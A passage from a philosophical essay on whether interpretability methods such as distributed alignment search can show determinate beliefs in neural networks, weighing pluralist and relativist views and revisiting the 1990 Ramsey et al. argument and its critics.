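The coordinate b − c has no effect on y, so the program that checks the hotel first now accounts for everything in the layer that affects y. A similar rotation of a and c gives the same result for the program that checks the train first, because a + c equals T. Requiring completeness therefore leaves a single description only if we have already ruled out rotating the activations.

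Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct description. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and no level is uniquely the mechanism. Sparse autoencoders divide the same activations into more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings, and there is no principled way to choose between the results. A network can therefore have many good descriptions, but descriptions at different levels can be compatible, as accounts of a cell and of its molecules are. The two butler programs are incompatible because they differ on which belief was idle.

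A second view is that the facts are relative to a class of maps, which is how Geiger and colleagues define implementation. Its main attraction is that it leaves little to opinion, because once someone has specified the rivals and the maps, the network determines which rivals fit. Woodward's definition of causation relative to a set of variables has the same advantage.

However, two researchers who choose different classes can reach opposite conclusions about M\*, and on this view there is no further fact for them to disagree about. People don't ordinarily seem to think of Clouseau's reasons as relative to anything. Geiger and colleagues also expect the appropriate restrictions to differ between biological and artificial systems, and between tasks. If so, "it used its belief about the hotel" might mean something different for Clouseau than for a network that follows the same steps.

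Explanatory pluralism is the view that several descriptions can be equally valid. Williams and colleagues recommend judging descriptions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best description may depend on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues add that people's preference for coherent accounts and definite conclusions is a reason to be suspicious of the demand for a single explanation. That preference may partly explain our sense that there must be one answer about Clouseau.

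Méloux and colleagues also identify a limit to this view. Explanations usually coexist without conflict because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways, but the explanations in their experiments shared a purpose and a method of simplifying. The two butler programs also share a purpose and a level of detail. A pluralist can use either program to control the network, but cannot consistently hold both that the belief about the train was used and that it was not. Accepting both programs therefore means accepting that there is no determinate answer to whether that belief was used.

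The most radical view is that there are no facts about beliefs at all. One could argue that a network has beliefs only if there is an answer about which belief was active, and that networks without such an answer therefore have no beliefs. But Ramsey and colleagues claim only that common sense expects there *typically* to be a determinate answer, which leaves room for exceptions. The two programs for the three-unit network also have a good deal in common. Under both, the network registers the news about the hotel and the train, and either piece of news is enough for the verdict.

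Stich himself came to doubt that mistakes in common-sense psychology show that beliefs do not exist. If a few false claims about a thing were enough to show that it did not exist, almost nothing would exist, because nearly every theory contains errors. At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that a theory can refer to something real even if most of its claims are false. On that view, chemists would seem entitled to say that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen. Stich once thought the right theory of reference lay between these extremes, but he came to think that no theory of reference is correct in such cases. He concluded that "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

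The view that the answer is relative to a class of maps best fits the networks discussed here. It explains why the answer for M\* changes with the maps we allow, and it is compatible with the network that has units H and K, where the answer is the same whichever maps we allow. Its weakness is that it does not specify which class to choose, and the answer for M\* depends on that choice.

### The 1990 argument reconsidered

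Ramsey and colleagues use a word processor to illustrate the kind of hidden encoding that would undermine their argument. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across many memory addresses, so that nobody could find the sentence by casual inspection, but someone who knew the addresses could erase it and leave the others intact. In the network whose units have the activations H + T and H − T, a researcher can use the alignment map in the same way to remove the belief about the hotel and leave the one about the train.

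A successful alignment in a language model would therefore be the kind of discovery they had in mind, but it would apply only to beliefs that are active while the network processes an input. It would not show that the weights store lasting beliefs separately. The map between the algorithm and the network would also have to be simple enough not to create the separation itself. Unrestricted maps can fit an algorithm to a network with random weights, so success with one of them would not count against the 1990 argument.

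Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked one step in the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. As they describe it, this step assumes that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then every representation they encode is active too. Forster and Saidel offered a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network where one can add or delete a single distributed representation.

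The network with the activations H + T and H − T is a similar case. When the activations are (1, −1), both units are active, but only the belief about the train is present. A critic could object that nothing in this network is really both separate and distributed, since the directions are separate and the units are shared. The 1990 conclusion still would not follow, because common sense requires only that beliefs can come, go and act separately, however many units each one occupies. A successful alignment in a trained language model would show that this kind of separation can also arise in a network that nobody designed to have it.

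Egan replies that a belief can be functionally discrete even if nothing in the theory of the network picks out the state that realises it. She compares this to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which is a discrete cause of the disease in molecular genetics, although the complex of chemicals that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. On her view, failing to find an alignment would not show that a network lacks beliefs, though finding one would explain how the network realises them.

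M\* shows the limit of this comparison. The chemicals that realise the gene produce the disease, even if biochemists have no reason to group them together, whereas D₁ produces nothing. A belief's physical basis may be untidy, but if the belief caused the verdict, some part of that basis must have contributed to the verdict.

In *Not The Mind's New Science?*, Van Gelder reversed the 1990 argument. He argued that if networks like the brain contain no discrete beliefs, and people plainly do have beliefs, then beliefs are not discrete inner states. He drew on two philosophers who already held this view. Gilbert Ryle thought that believing something meant being disposed to behave in a wide variety of ways. Ryle's student Daniel Dennett thought that beliefs were abstract states we attribute to a whole system to predict its behaviour. Van Gelder compared the mind to an economy, which includes consumers,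 rules and exchanges as well as factories. Studying only the machinery that produces behaviour would then be like studying only the factories.

Van Gelder foresaw that researchers might claim to find beliefs in a network with some powerful new method of analysis, but he thought Ramsey and colleagues had apparently dealt with this reply. Distributed alignment search is such a method. If it found separate beliefs in networks of the relevant sort, van Gelder could no longer infer from the absence of discrete states that beliefs are not inner states.

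A successful interchange intervention would not refute Ryle or Dennett. Van Gelder warns against confusing a belief with the causes of the behaviour that justifies attributing it. A follower of Dennett could accept that H is a real variable in the network but deny that it is the belief about the hotel. Two systems could always behave alike even though one checks the hotel first and the other checks the train first. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, both systems have the same beliefs, and the difference in how they reached the verdict is a fact about their machinery, not about which belief either used. Swapping activations could still reveal that difference.
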